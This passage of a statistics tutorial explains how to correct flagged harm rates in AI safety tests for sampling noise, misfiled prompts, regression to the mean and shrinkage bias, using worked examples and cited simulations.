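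where $r$ is the correlation of the true rates. With a reliability of 0.72 for both models, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.43. Spearman's correction recovers the 0.60.

The formula also gives a ceiling on correlations with a noisy reference. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) scores models' estimates against the average answers of survey respondents in different societies. Even estimates that matched every society's true average would correlate with the survey averages at only 0.90, because about a fifth of the variance between societies in the survey is sampling noise.

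Independent errors are the exception when both models answer the same prompts. If the 25 fraud prompts happen to be unusually good at eliciting harmful answers, they raise both models' rates for fraud. With equal reliabilities and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the observed correlation becomes

$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.57. Correcting this by dividing by 0.72 gives 0.79, which is further from the true value than 0.57 is. If two models' true subgroup harm rates were uncorrelated, the observed correlation would be 0.14, and the correction would raise it to 0.19.

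A shared judge can cause larger errors. If two models never give a harmful answer, but the judge's false alarm rate ranges from 1% in some subgroups to 15% in others, the models' flagged rates would be almost perfectly correlated in a very large test. Measured reliability would also be close to 1, so Spearman's formula would barely change the correlation.

To avoid testing both models on the same prompts, the tester can split each subgroup's prompts at random, take the old model's rate from one half and the new model's from the other, and correct with reliabilities for tests of that size. Li and Ni (2026) did something similar in *Measured or Real?* with two scores of how hard an image is for a model to learn. The scores change with the seed, the random starting point of a training run, and when both came from the same run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In simulations, an error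 correlation of 0.3 added about 0.15 to the estimate, so they took the two scores from different runs. This gave a correlation of 0.64 before correction and 0.88 after.

Testing two models on the same prompts is better for directly comparing their harm rates, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels the noise they share. With equal error variances and an error correlation of $\rho$ = 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with different prompts.

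Spearman's correction can also return impossible values. Li and Ni applied it within each of 100 image classes, using scores from two runs, and got correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 of them. The largest was about 24,000, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the corrected correlation has infinite mean squared error even when the original correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs.

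Their own, more cautious rule leaves the correlation uncorrected unless both reliabilities are significantly above zero. When they are, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates. In simulations with 500 units, the rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, it left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs.

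The eight subgroups in the running example would pass the test, but with so few subgroups, the upper bound on the reliability is about 0.89. If the second model's rates were equally reliable, the rule would raise a correlation of 0.43 to only 0.49. Both correlations are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.43 across eight subgroups runs from about −0.39 to 0.87.

### Calibration when the outcome's errors are related to the predictor's

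Suppose the developer instead regresses the new model's rate on the old model's to see how much of each weakness has carried over. If the true slope is 0.50, the reliability is 0.72, both sets of rates are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then the fitted slope is 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50. Attenuation lowers the slope to 0.36, and the fitted slope is correct only because the shared errors happen to add back the missing 0.14. Ordinary regression calibration would raise it to 0.69.

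Shaw and colleagues extended regression calibration to this situation. With $Z$ for other variables measured without error, the expected value of the noisy outcome is

$$E[W_2 \mid W_1, Z] = \alpha + \beta\,E[X_1 \mid W_1, Z] + \gamma Z + E[U_2 \mid W_1, Z].$$

The last term is the part of the outcome's error that can be predicted from the noisy predictor. The analyst estimates this term, subtracts it from $W_2$, and regresses the remainder on the calibrated predictor and $Z$. In the example, the term has a slope of 0.14, so subtracting it leaves a slope of 0.36, and calibrating the predictor restores the slope to 0.50.

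The method works only if the data identify that term, meaning that they are enough to determine it. Shaw and colleagues describe three kinds of data that are:

- **Repeats of both measurements for some units.** The errors must average zero, have no connection with the true values or with $Z$, and be independent from one occasion to the next. They may be correlated within an occasion. Half the covariance between the two changes, $\mathrm{Cov}(W_1 - W_1',\, W_2 - W_2')/2$, then estimates the covariance of the errors.
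- **The true values of both variables for a random subset.** The analyst can observe the errors directly, so they may be biased and may depend on the true values or on $Z$.
- **A second, different measurement of both variables for a random subset.** Its errors must average zero and be independent of everything else. The main measurements may then be biased, and nobody needs to see the true values.

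For flagged rates, repeat tests would have to use new prompts. But a tester who has the results for each prompt does not need repeats, because the covariance between the two models' flags within a subgroup, divided by the number of prompts, estimates the covariance of the sampling errors in their flagged rates. Recovering the rates at which the judge would flag responses this way requires no gold labels, but correcting for the judge's consistent errors requires one of the other two kinds of data.

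In simulations by Shaw and colleagues with a reliability of one half, the uncorrected slope was about 50% too low when the errors were uncorrelated, 25% too low when their correlation was 0.5, and 75% too low when it was −0.5. When at least 50 units had repeats, the average corrected slope was usually within about 5% of the true slope. When only 25 did, the corrected slope was erratic, and in one setting a slope of 1 had a standard error of 2.5. A test with eight subgroups has far fewer units than either.

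They also applied the method to the diets of 29,294 women, regressing reported energy intake on reported protein density, both on a log scale. They could check the reports of 544 of the women against urine tests and similar biomarkers. The correction changed the slope from −0.14 to −0.31, but the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.43. Analyzing only the women with biomarkers gave a slope of −0.34 with a p-value of 0.07. The other questionnaires added very little, so a tester with a small set of good measurements should first analyze those alone.

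The method is for continuous outcomes such as rates, not for the binary label on a single response. A judge can err on a harmful response only by calling it harmless, so its errors on harmful responses cannot average zero. Shaw and Shepherd also question whether calibration for outcome error is worth developing further. Where true values exist for a subset, they favour multiple imputation, which uses a model to fill in the missing values several times, or generalized raking, which reweights the subset to match the full data.

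### Prompts in the wrong subgroup

So far we have assumed the tester knows which subgroup each prompt belongs to. If an automatic classifier sorts the prompts, the subgroup label becomes a noisy predictor, and the estimated gap in harm rates does shrink.

Take two categories with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Of the prompts filed under the first, a share $a$ really belong there and the rest belong to the second. Of those filed under the second, a share $b$ are correct. If misfiled prompts are as likely to produce harm as the rest of their true category, the apparent rates are $ap_1 + (1-a)p_2$ and $(1-b)p_1 + bp_2$. Subtracting gives

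$$(a + b - 1)(p_1 - p_2).$$

If 90% of the labels in each category are correct, the attenuation factor is 0.8. True harm rates of 40% and 10% then appear as 37% and 13%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. Dividing the observed gap by 0.8 restores the true gap but also increases the standard error by a quarter.

The shares $a$ and $b$ are the proportions of prompts filed under each heading that belong there, and either can be much lower than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of prompts right in both categories, but only 100 of 1,000 prompts are about self-harm and the other 900 are about fraud. It files 90 self-harm prompts correctly and adds 90 fraud prompts to them. Only half of the prompts filed under self-harm are about self-harm, while almost 99% of those filed under fraud are about fraud, and the factor drops to 0.49.

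The formula fails if misfiling is related to harm. A classifier that reads the response as well as the prompt might put any prompt that got an alarming answer in the first category. Suppose each category has 100 prompts, with the harm rates above. The classifier moves all ten harmful cases from the second category to the first, and moves ten random cases, four of them harmful, from the first to the second. Each category is still 90% correct, but the apparent harm rates are now 46% and 4%. The gap has grown from 30 points to 42, and dividing by 0.8 would increase it to 52.5.

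With three or more categories, misfiling can widen the gap between two of them even when it is unrelated to harm. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this as another exception to the usual bias towards zero. If three categories have true rates of 5%, 10% and 50%, and a fifth of the prompts filed under the second belong to the third, the second appears to have a rate of 18%. Its gap from the first grows from 5 points to 13. To correct this, the tester has to estimate what share of the prompts filed under each category truly belongs to each one, and solve for all the rates together.

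Regression calibration is suitable here because the error is in the predictor. The tester replaces the category label with the probability that a prompt belongs to the first category, given the label the classifier assigned. In the two-category example, this probability is 0.9 for prompts with one label and 0.1 for prompts with the other. The harm rate differs by 24 points between the two groups and the probability differs by 0.8, so the slope is 24/0.8 = 30 points.

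Using the same probabilities as weights makes the attenuation worse. Counting each prompt as 0.9 of one category and 0.1 of the other gives rates of 34.6% and 15.4%, a gap of 19 points. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies this kind of weighting for disparities between demographic groups and cites earlier work on when it gives wrong estimates. A key factor is how much the outcome still differs between the true groups once the estimated probability is known. In the example, it differs by the full 30 points.

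The tester needs people to check the categories of a random sample of prompts from each file, but doesn't need them to label harm. If they checked 50 in each and found 90% correct, the factor would be 0.8 with a 95% interval from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the corrected gap could be from 26 to 35 points before allowing for sampling noise in the harm rates. For a test of 200 prompts, it is simpler to read them all and refile any that are in the wrong category. The correction is more useful for large sets that only a classifier can sort, such as records of deployment traffic.

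Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether a gap is below a limit. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same identity to train classifiers when group labels are noisy, and tightens the permitted gap. With a factor of 0.8, a limit of 10 points on the true gap becomes a limit of 8 points on the measured gap.

### Prompts sorted by an earlier run

Testers also divide prompts into "hard" and "easy" by how a model did on them before. Suppose the chance of a flagged response averages 20% and varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The tester collects one response to each prompt and labels the prompt hard if the response is flagged and easy otherwise. In that run, the flagged rate is 100% for hard prompts and 0% for easy ones, by construction.

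Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be 1 if a prompt's response is flagged in the first and second run, and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two groups in the second run is the slope of $F_2$ on $F_1$,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F_1, F_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(F_1)} = \frac{V}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \frac{0.04}{0.16} = 0.25,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the prompts' chances and $\bar p$ their mean. On the rerun the hard prompts have a flagged rate of 40% and the easy ones 15%. Many prompts entered the hard group because of one unlucky response, and their luck doesn't carry over. This is regression to the mean.

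Retesting only the flagged prompts can make a useless intervention look successful. A developer who retrained the model on those prompts and tested it on them again would see the harm rate fall from 100% to 40% even if the retraining had done nothing. Comparing a new model with an old one on prompts that the old one failed is misleading for the same reason, unless the tester also collects fresh responses from the old model.

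To fix this, the tester can sort prompts on one set of responses and score them on another. The random errors in the two sets are independent, so each group's average in the second set is an unbiased estimate of the true flag rate of its prompts. With two responses per prompt, the tester can sort on the first and score on the second, then swap them and average the results, so that both responses are used for scoring.

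Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, followed this procedure in a study of whether models improve by training on their own answers. They ran a model eight times on each of 10,999 mathematics problems and kept 1,163 that it solved about half the time. They then ran 128 new attempts at each of those problems and used only these results as the baseline. The average solve rate rose slightly, from 52% to 55%, but the individual rates spread well beyond the range used for selection. This left fewer borderline problems than planned, which reduced statistical power but could not create a false improvement.

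Selecting prompts by one model's failures and then scoring other models also keeps the luck in the selection out of the scores, but "hard" then means hard for the first model. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 items. One condition for inclusion was that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had answered the original question wrongly in all eight attempts. Nine other models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full benchmark, though their task was to find errors in reasoning, not to answer the question. Eight failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time.

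*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has two hard subsets for testing judges. The first contains the 245 of 2,092 items that at least one of seven judges got wrong, and the paper acknowledges that this choice favours items those particular judges find difficult. For the second, a language model rewrote ordinary items so that both of the answers being compared had visible flaws. The second subset doesn't depend on any judge's earlier mistakes, so those judges' scores on it have no built-in tendency to rise on a retest.

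A fresh run removes only the effect of chance in the first run. The hard group still contains prompts that are not especially hard. These tend to be the less harmful ones, so the factor $a + b - 1$ does not correct for them. If the judge wrongly flags every response that mentions a certain drug, prompts about that drug will look hard in every run.

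## Shrinking subgroup rates without any true labels

A subgroup can look dangerous because of an unlucky draw of prompts, just as a prompt can look hard after one run because of an unlucky response. Subgroup H in the running example had the highest flagged rate of the eight, 48%, and a fresh set of 25 prompts would probably give a lower one. The tester can estimate how much lower from the original results, without gold labels or a second round, because the size of the sampling noise can be calculated from the number of prompts.

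### Estimating the reliability from a single test

As before, $W$ is a subgroup's flagged rate in the test, and $X$ is the rate at which the judge would flag responses to all prompts in that subgroup's population. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of $W$ leaves the variance of $X$.

With $n$ independent prompts and one response to each, the sampling variance of a flagged rate is $X(1-X)/n$. The tester doesn't know $X$, and using $W$ in its place gives an answer that is slightly too low on average, because the expected value of $W(1-W)$ is only $(n-1)/n$ times $X(1-X)$. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias. For $k$ subgroups of equal size, with $s_W^2$ for the observed variance of the flagged rates,

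$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(U) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{W_g(1-W_g)}{n-1}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{s_W^2 - \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(U)}{s_W^2}.$$

In the running example, the squared distances from the 20% mean add up to 0.1472, so the observed variance is 0.1472/7 = 0.0210. The average of $W(1-W)$ is 0.1416, so the sampling variance is 0.1416/24 = 0.0059. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves 0.0151 for the variance of the underlying rates, so the reliability is 0.0151/0.0210 = 0.72.

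Earlier, estimating $\lambda$ required a second measurement of every subgroup. Here the 25 prompts in a subgroup serve as repeated measurements of its rate, and the flagged rate is their mean. If the tester collects several responses to each prompt, the binomial formula no longer applies. The tester can then estimate the noise variance by calculating the flagged share for each prompt and dividing the variance of those shares within the subgroup by the number of prompts. Treating every response as a separate prompt would usually underestimate the noise and overestimate $\lambda$.

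Shrinkage moves each flagged rate towards the mean, keeping only the fraction $\lambda$ of its distance:

| Subgroup | Flagged rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8.5% |
| B | 8% | 11.4% |
| C | 12% | 14.2% |
| D | 12% | 14.2% |
| E | 20% | 20.0% |
| F | 24% | 22.9% |
| G | 32% | 28.6% |
| H | 48% | 40.2% |

The gap between H and A falls from 44 points to about 32, as it did with the calibrated predictions earlier. If 0.72 is the right reliability, the average squared error of the eight estimates falls by 28%, and the typical error falls from 7.7 points to 6.5.

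The shrunken rates estimate how often the judge would flag responses, not how often the model does harm, because $X$ still contains the judge's mistakes.

### The link with regression calibration

The shrunken rate is the expected value of $X$ given $W$, which regression calibration substitutes for a noisy predictor. *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* describes the procedure for repeated measurements, where the substitute is the best linear predictor of the true value given the mean of the measurements. Whittemore (1989), in *Errors-in-Variables Regression Using Stein Estimates*, used the output of a well-known shrinkage estimator as the predictor in a regression and obtained slopes that converge on the true slope in the classical linear model. Her method assumes normally distributed error with a known variance. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not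 correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) finds that using shrunken values as predictors works only under strong assumptions.

Shrinkage multiplies a gap between two flagged rates by $\lambda$, while correcting for attenuation divides a slope by the same $\lambda$.

Shrinking gaps is consistent with the earlier result that the raw gap between two subgroups chosen in advance is right on average, because that result concerns repeated tests of the same two subgroups. The shrunken gap between B and G, 17 points instead of the observed 24, estimates the average true gap among all pairs of subgroups that score 24 points apart.

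The second answer assumes that nothing known beforehand sets B and G apart from the rest of the collection. The raw gap and its interval avoid that assumption when the comparison was planned in advance. In a table of many subgroups, readers tend to notice the extremes, so the shrunken rates are the better guide.

### Better versions of the estimate

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It is Bayesian because it combines each measurement with a prior distribution of true values, and empirical because it estimates that distribution from the same data. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator of this type for three or more averages whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw averages, whatever the true values are.

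Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The estimated reliability was only 0.21, so they moved every average most of the way to the common mean. On a scale that gives each raw average the same variance, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, who started at .400. The formula predicted .290 for the rest of the season, but he hit .346.

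Their formula shrinks a little less than the subtraction method. The estimate of $1-\lambda$ divides by the observed variance, and with few subgroups the reciprocal of a noisy variance is too large on average. Replacing $k-1$ with $k-3$ corrects for this. For the eight subgroups, the correction multiplies 0.28 by 5/7, which raises $\lambda$ from 0.72 to 0.80 and puts H at 42.4% and A at 7.2%. This change in $\lambda$ is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

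**Shrinking towards a prediction.** The common mean is a poor target if the tester knows something relevant about the subgroups. Suppose, as in the earlier language example, that flagged rates average 12.5% in English and 27.5% in other languages. Each subgroup should then move towards the mean for its own language. If G is one of the non-English subgroups, its 32% becomes 30.3% instead of 28.6%. In general the tester fits a regression that predicts the flagged rate from the subgroup's features and shrinks towards the prediction $f_g$:

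$$\hat X_g = f_g + \frac{A}{A + \sigma_g^2}\,(W_g - f_g),$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the subgroup's sampling variance and $A$ is the variance of the true rates around their predictions. The tester estimates $A$ by subtraction, as before, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. When the features predict well, $A$ is small and the estimate stays close to the prediction. With a linear regression this is the Fay–Herriot model, which two statisticians published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places from survey data.

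**The beta-binomial model.** The formulas so far treat the noise as if it had the same normal distribution in every subgroup. Flagged rates near zero have skewed distributions and smaller errors, and the beta-binomial model allows for both. It assumes that the number of flags $y$ among $n$ prompts is binomial and that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $a$ and $b$. The shrunken rate is

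$$\hat X = \frac{y + a}{n + a + b}.$$

This amounts to adding $a+b$ imaginary prompts to each subgroup, of which $a$ are flagged. Matching the running example's mean of 20% and variance of 0.0151 gives $a$ = 1.9 and $b$ = 7.7. The point estimates are almost the same as in the table, but the uncertainty now depends on the rate. Subgroup A's 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 20%, and H's from about 25% to 57%. A subgroup with no flags in 25 prompts would get an estimate of 5.5%, which is more believable than a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

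A fully Bayesian version also gives $a$ and $b$ a distribution, so that the intervals include the uncertainty about them. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe such a statistical model for benchmark tasks of very different sizes. In their example, two models score equally on two large tasks, but on a small third task one gets 115 of 200 questions right and the other gets 100. An ordinary bootstrap finds no clear difference in the averages, but the Bayesian analysis does.

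However, their prior for each model carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions, and it already puts the better model at 52.5% and the other at 50%, so the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. A tester comparing subgroups should estimate the prior from the flagged rates, or at least give every subgroup the same prior.

### Tests on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of shrinkage for language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They used 12 multiple-choice datasets and four small open models, and divided the questions into subgroups by topic or task. From each dataset they drew small samples, with as few as ten questions in some subgroups, and compared three estimates of each subgroup's accuracy: the raw average, a regression prediction based on features such as the model's confidence and the topic, and the empirical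 Bayes combination of the two. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and used the accuracy on the full dataset as the truth.

The combination's mean squared error was about 30% lower than that of the raw averages and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. When every subgroup had the same number of questions, the typical reduction relative to raw averages was 19% with ten questions, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. The regression alone did worse relative to the raw averages as the samples grew. With 50 questions its error was typically 52% larger than theirs, because more data reduces noise but doesn't correct a biased prediction.

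Shrinkage didn't always help. On one set of text-generation tasks, where most subgroups were large, the combined estimate had an error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the raw averages. The choice of features mattered less than one might expect. Removing the model's identity or its confidence scores from the regression hurt most, while removing the topic information made little difference. This suggests that the wording of a harm category may not help much in predicting its flagged rate.

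The 95% intervals were 20% narrower than those for the raw averages, and on most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. But the 95% guarantee applies only to the average coverage over all subgroups. With 40 subgroups, the intervals could miss the two most unusual ones every time and still average 95%, as long as they always covered the rest.

These results are for accuracy, on datasets with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. The mathematics is the same for flagged rates, so shrinkage should help about as much in a safety test with many categories and a few dozen prompts in each. It should help less in a test with eight subgroups, for reasons explained below.

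The UK AI Security Institute has published software for hierarchical models, in which subgroups belong to domains and each level borrows information from the one above. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends the software especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The paper demonstrates it on tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, but does not compare its estimates with known true rates.

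In the first example, one model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's interval for coding accuracy, 44% to 49%, is nearly the same as the ordinary binomial interval, as expected with so much data. Another example, more relevant to small safety tests, used 165 tasks that several models attempted ten times each. Most tasks had a success rate close to 0% or 100%, and a beta-binomial model with a separate success probability for each task fitted the results better than a plain binomial model.

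The default settings can shrink the rates too much in a small test. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the true flagged rates in the running example have a spread of nearly 0.8. Thousands of questions per domain can override such a prior, but with only 25 prompts per subgroup, the model would pull all eight rates almost to the mean.

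### When the estimated reliability is wrong

With eight subgroups, $\lambda$ is very uncertain. If the true rates and the noise are roughly normal, an 80% interval for the running example runs from 0.52 to 0.89, and a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.93. Across the 95% interval, H's shrunken rate ranges from 30% to 46%. With forty subgroups and the same estimate of $\lambda$, the 95% interval would run from 0.58 to 0.83.

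With few subgroups, the estimated reliability $\lambda$ can also be zero. If the true reliability were 0.5, about one test in six with eight subgroups would show less variance than sampling noise alone should produce. The formula would then assign every subgroup the same rate, although half of the variance in such tests comes from real differences. Uncertainty about $\lambda$ also reduces the benefit of shrinking. With eight subgroups and a true reliability of 0.72, the James–Stein rule reduces the squared error by about 17% on average, compared with 28% if the tester knew the mean and $\lambda$ exactly.

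A Bayesian model can average over the plausible values of $\lambda$, but with few subgroups the answer then depends on the prior. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, reanalyzed a clinical trial of a lymphoma drug for three groups of patients with low, intermediate and high risk scores. The low-risk group had only 40 events (progression or death), and its raw hazard ratio was 1.17, which would mean that the new treatment made these events more likely (a ratio below 1 favours it). Shrinking the three groups towards the overall result turned this apparent harm into a benefit under every prior, but the low-risk group's estimated ratio was 0.89, 0.78 or 0.72 depending on which prior the analyst chose.

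When prompts are related, the binomial formula understates the sampling variance, so the estimate of $\lambda$ is too high and the tester shrinks too little. The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. But if a tester writes five versions of the same request, the model will tend to refuse all of them or none, so the five provide little more information than one.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.6. They ran four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for probing the security of language models, 25 times on each of two small open models. Their method converts each prompt to a vector that represents its meaning and groups prompts with similar vectors. A hierarchical model then assigns a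 single success rate to each group and averages the groups equally. The number of groups is uncertain, and the model infers it from the results.

In the running example, a factor of 1.3 would lower $\lambda$ from 0.72 to about 0.64, and a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.44. At a factor of 3.6, sampling noise would explain all the variation between the subgroups. The tester can reduce the problem by grouping near-duplicates before the analysis and calculating the sampling variance from the groups.

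The grouping also improved predictions for prompts that Llewellyn and colleagues had set aside, reducing the average error by between 4% and 73%. These prompts came from the same groups as the prompts used for fitting, so the result shows that the method predicts similar prompts well but does not show that it would predict new kinds of attack. Weighting groups equally also changes what the estimate means. For one set of attacks, the success rate on one model was 31% when every prompt counted equally and about 25% when every group did. Which figure is right depends on whether the population of interest contains as many near-duplicates as the test. This method pools information between related prompts within a subgroup, so a tester who wants to pool between subgroups still needs a second level of shrinkage.

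### Unusual subgroups

Even with the right $\lambda$, the shrunken rates are less spread out than the true rates. In the running example, their standard deviation is 10.4 points, compared with the earlier estimate of 12.3 for the true rates. This is because each shrunken rate is the centre of a range of plausible values, and the centres vary less than the values themselves. A report of how much subgroups differ should therefore use the 12.3-point estimate.

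The more serious problem for safety is that shrinkage moves a truly dangerous subgroup towards the average along with those that scored high by chance. Suppose seven subgroups of 25 prompts have a true flagged rate of 10% and one has a rate of 60%. The outlier raises the observed variance enough that $\lambda$ is about 0.88, and a measured rate of 60% shrinks only to 55%. With 39 ordinary subgroups instead of seven, $\lambda$ is about 0.63 and the same measurement shrinks to 42%. With 199, it shrinks to 23%. A developer who adds harmless categories to a test would therefore make the dangerous one look safer, even though its own results had not changed.

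*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in simulated clinical trials. As the researchers added characteristics that did not influence the treatment's effect, the bias grew for the one subgroup in which the treatment did not work.

Their simulations also compared raw estimates with several shrinkage methods, including the horseshoe, a prior that pulls small deviations strongly towards zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. The horseshoe mainly helped the 121 subgroups whose true effect was close to the overall effect, lowering their typical error from 0.22 to 0.14 on the log hazard scale. For the 29 that differed by more than about 10%, the typical error fell only from 0.24 to 0.23, and the estimates became biased towards the average. The 95% intervals for these 29 covered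 the true effect in only 89% of trials on average, and in 78% for the worst subgroup.

So nearly all of the improvement went to subgroups that were already close to the average. A safety tester usually cares more about the subgroups far from it. Fogliato and colleagues similarly warn that someone interested in only some subgroups should not choose a method that minimizes the average error over all of them.

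As one remedy, Efron and Morris describe a version of Stein's rule that caps how many standard errors any estimate can move. With 18 players, the full rule can make the expected squared error for a single player up to 4.6 times that of the raw average. A cap that keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total squared error lowers this worst case to 1.5 times. With this cap, the prediction for Clemente was .351, close to the .346 he achieved, and the total squared error rose only from 5.0 to 5.8.

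Testers can also keep subgroups that are known to differ out of the common pool. If a tester has reason to expect that a new type of attack will work much better than the rest, the tester should leave its flagged rate unshrunk or shrink it towards a separate prediction. The tester has to decide this before seeing the results, because exempting whichever subgroup scores highest would bring back the exaggeration that shrinkage is supposed to remove.

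### Choosing the worst subgroup

Developers often use a table of flagged rates to decide which subgroup to work on first. The highest raw rate tends to be too high, and shrinkage corrects for this on average if its assumptions hold. Among subgroups that score 48%, the true rates would average 40%, even when the tester picks subgroup H because it scored highest.

The clinical-trial simulations test both the choice of subgroup and the estimate for it. In one scenario, the treatment worked in every subgroup except one, which contained 30% of the patients. Wolbers and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials in 2024 and counted how often each method ranked that subgroup as the worst of 25:

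| Method | Found the ineffective subgroup |
|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 51% |
| Lasso | 52% |
| Ridge | 20% |
| Horseshoe | 65% |
| Model averaging | 66% |

Lasso and ridge penalize the size of the differences between subgroups, and model averaging combines models that each allow one subgroup to differ. Only ridge did clearly worse than the raw estimates. It penalizes the square of each difference, which is equivalent to assuming that the differences are normally distributed. That assumption alone probably does not explain ridge's poor result, because a Bayesian model with normal priors found the ineffective subgroup 62% of the time in the 2026 simulations. A more likely cause is the strength of the penalty, which the 2024 study set by cross-validation.

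All the shrinkage methods in the main 2026 comparison beat the raw estimates on this scenario, with success rates from 63% to 67%. In a second set of simulations with a continuous outcome, the raw estimates found the worst subgroup 70% of the time and the shrinkage methods 77% to 90%. Part of this second gain came from adjusting for patient characteristics that predict the outcome, which the methods near 90% did. Simpler shrinkage methods rose from under 80% to almost 90% when Wolbers and colleagues gave them the same adjustment.

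In the first scenario, the raw hazard ratio for whichever subgroup came out worst was about a third too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 81% of the time. Shrinkage removed most of this bias and raised the coverage to around 90%. But for the subgroup in which the treatment did not work, the raw estimate was right on average, while the shrunken estimates made the treatment look 9% to 21% better than it was. A developer who sees the results of only one test cannot know which situation applies to the subgroup that came out worst.

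Shrinkage can improve the ranking only if it moves some subgroups' estimates further than others. The simulated subgroups contained from 15% to 80% of the patients, and estimates from the small ones moved more. In the running example every subgroup has 25 prompts, so shrinking towards the common mean leaves the order unchanged and H still ranks first. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that H's true flagged rate exceeds G's is about 85%. To estimate H's rate without a selection effect, the tester could run another 100 prompts on H alone, which would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

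## Subgroups of unequal size and questions about risk thresholds

The subgroups in the running example all have 25 prompts, but subgroup sizes in real tests are often unequal. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for filters that check images against a content policy, has 386 items on nudity and sexual content in one of its evaluation tracks and only 37 on intellectual property and brand safety. At a rate of 20%, those counts give standard errors of 2.0 and 6.6 percentage points. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, sorts the prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and finds too many on fraud and sexual content and too few on self-harm. Its own test has ten prompts in every category, so the category estimates are all very noisy, to roughly the same degree.

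When the subgroups' measured rates are equally noisy, a developer can correct an attenuated slope either by dividing it by the reliability or by using shrunken rates as the predictor. These two corrections can give different slopes when the noise is unequal.

### When shrunken rates give the wrong slope

*Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, by the economists Jiafeng Chen, Jiaying Gu and Soonwoo Kwon, compares the two corrections. As before, $Y$ is a subgroup's incident rate, $W$ its flagged rate in the test, and $X$ the flagged rate in its whole population of prompts. The classical estimator of the slope is

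$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W) - \overline{\sigma^2}},$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of the subgroups' sampling variances $\sigma_g^2$. The denominator estimates $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and it doesn't matter which subgroups are the noisy ones.

The alternative is to shrink each flagged rate by its own reliability, $\lambda_g = \mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\sigma_g^2)$, and regress $Y$ on the shrunken rate $\hat X$. If every subgroup is equally noisy, all the $\lambda_g$ equal one $\lambda$, and

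$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)} = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)}{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(W)},$$

which is the classical estimator again. To see what happens otherwise, write $Y = \alpha + \beta X + \eta$, where $\beta$ is the slope of the best straight line through the true rates, so that $\eta$ has no correlation with $X$. The slope on the shrunken rates is then

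$$\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat X)}.$$

This equals $\beta$ if the first fraction is one and the second is zero. The first fraction is one if the true rates have the same mean and variance at every noise level, a condition called precision independence. The second can differ from zero because $\hat X$ depends on $\sigma_g$ as well as on $W$. If noisier subgroups have more or fewer incidents than expected from their true rates, $\eta$ may be correlated with $\hat X$ even though it isn't correlated with $X$.

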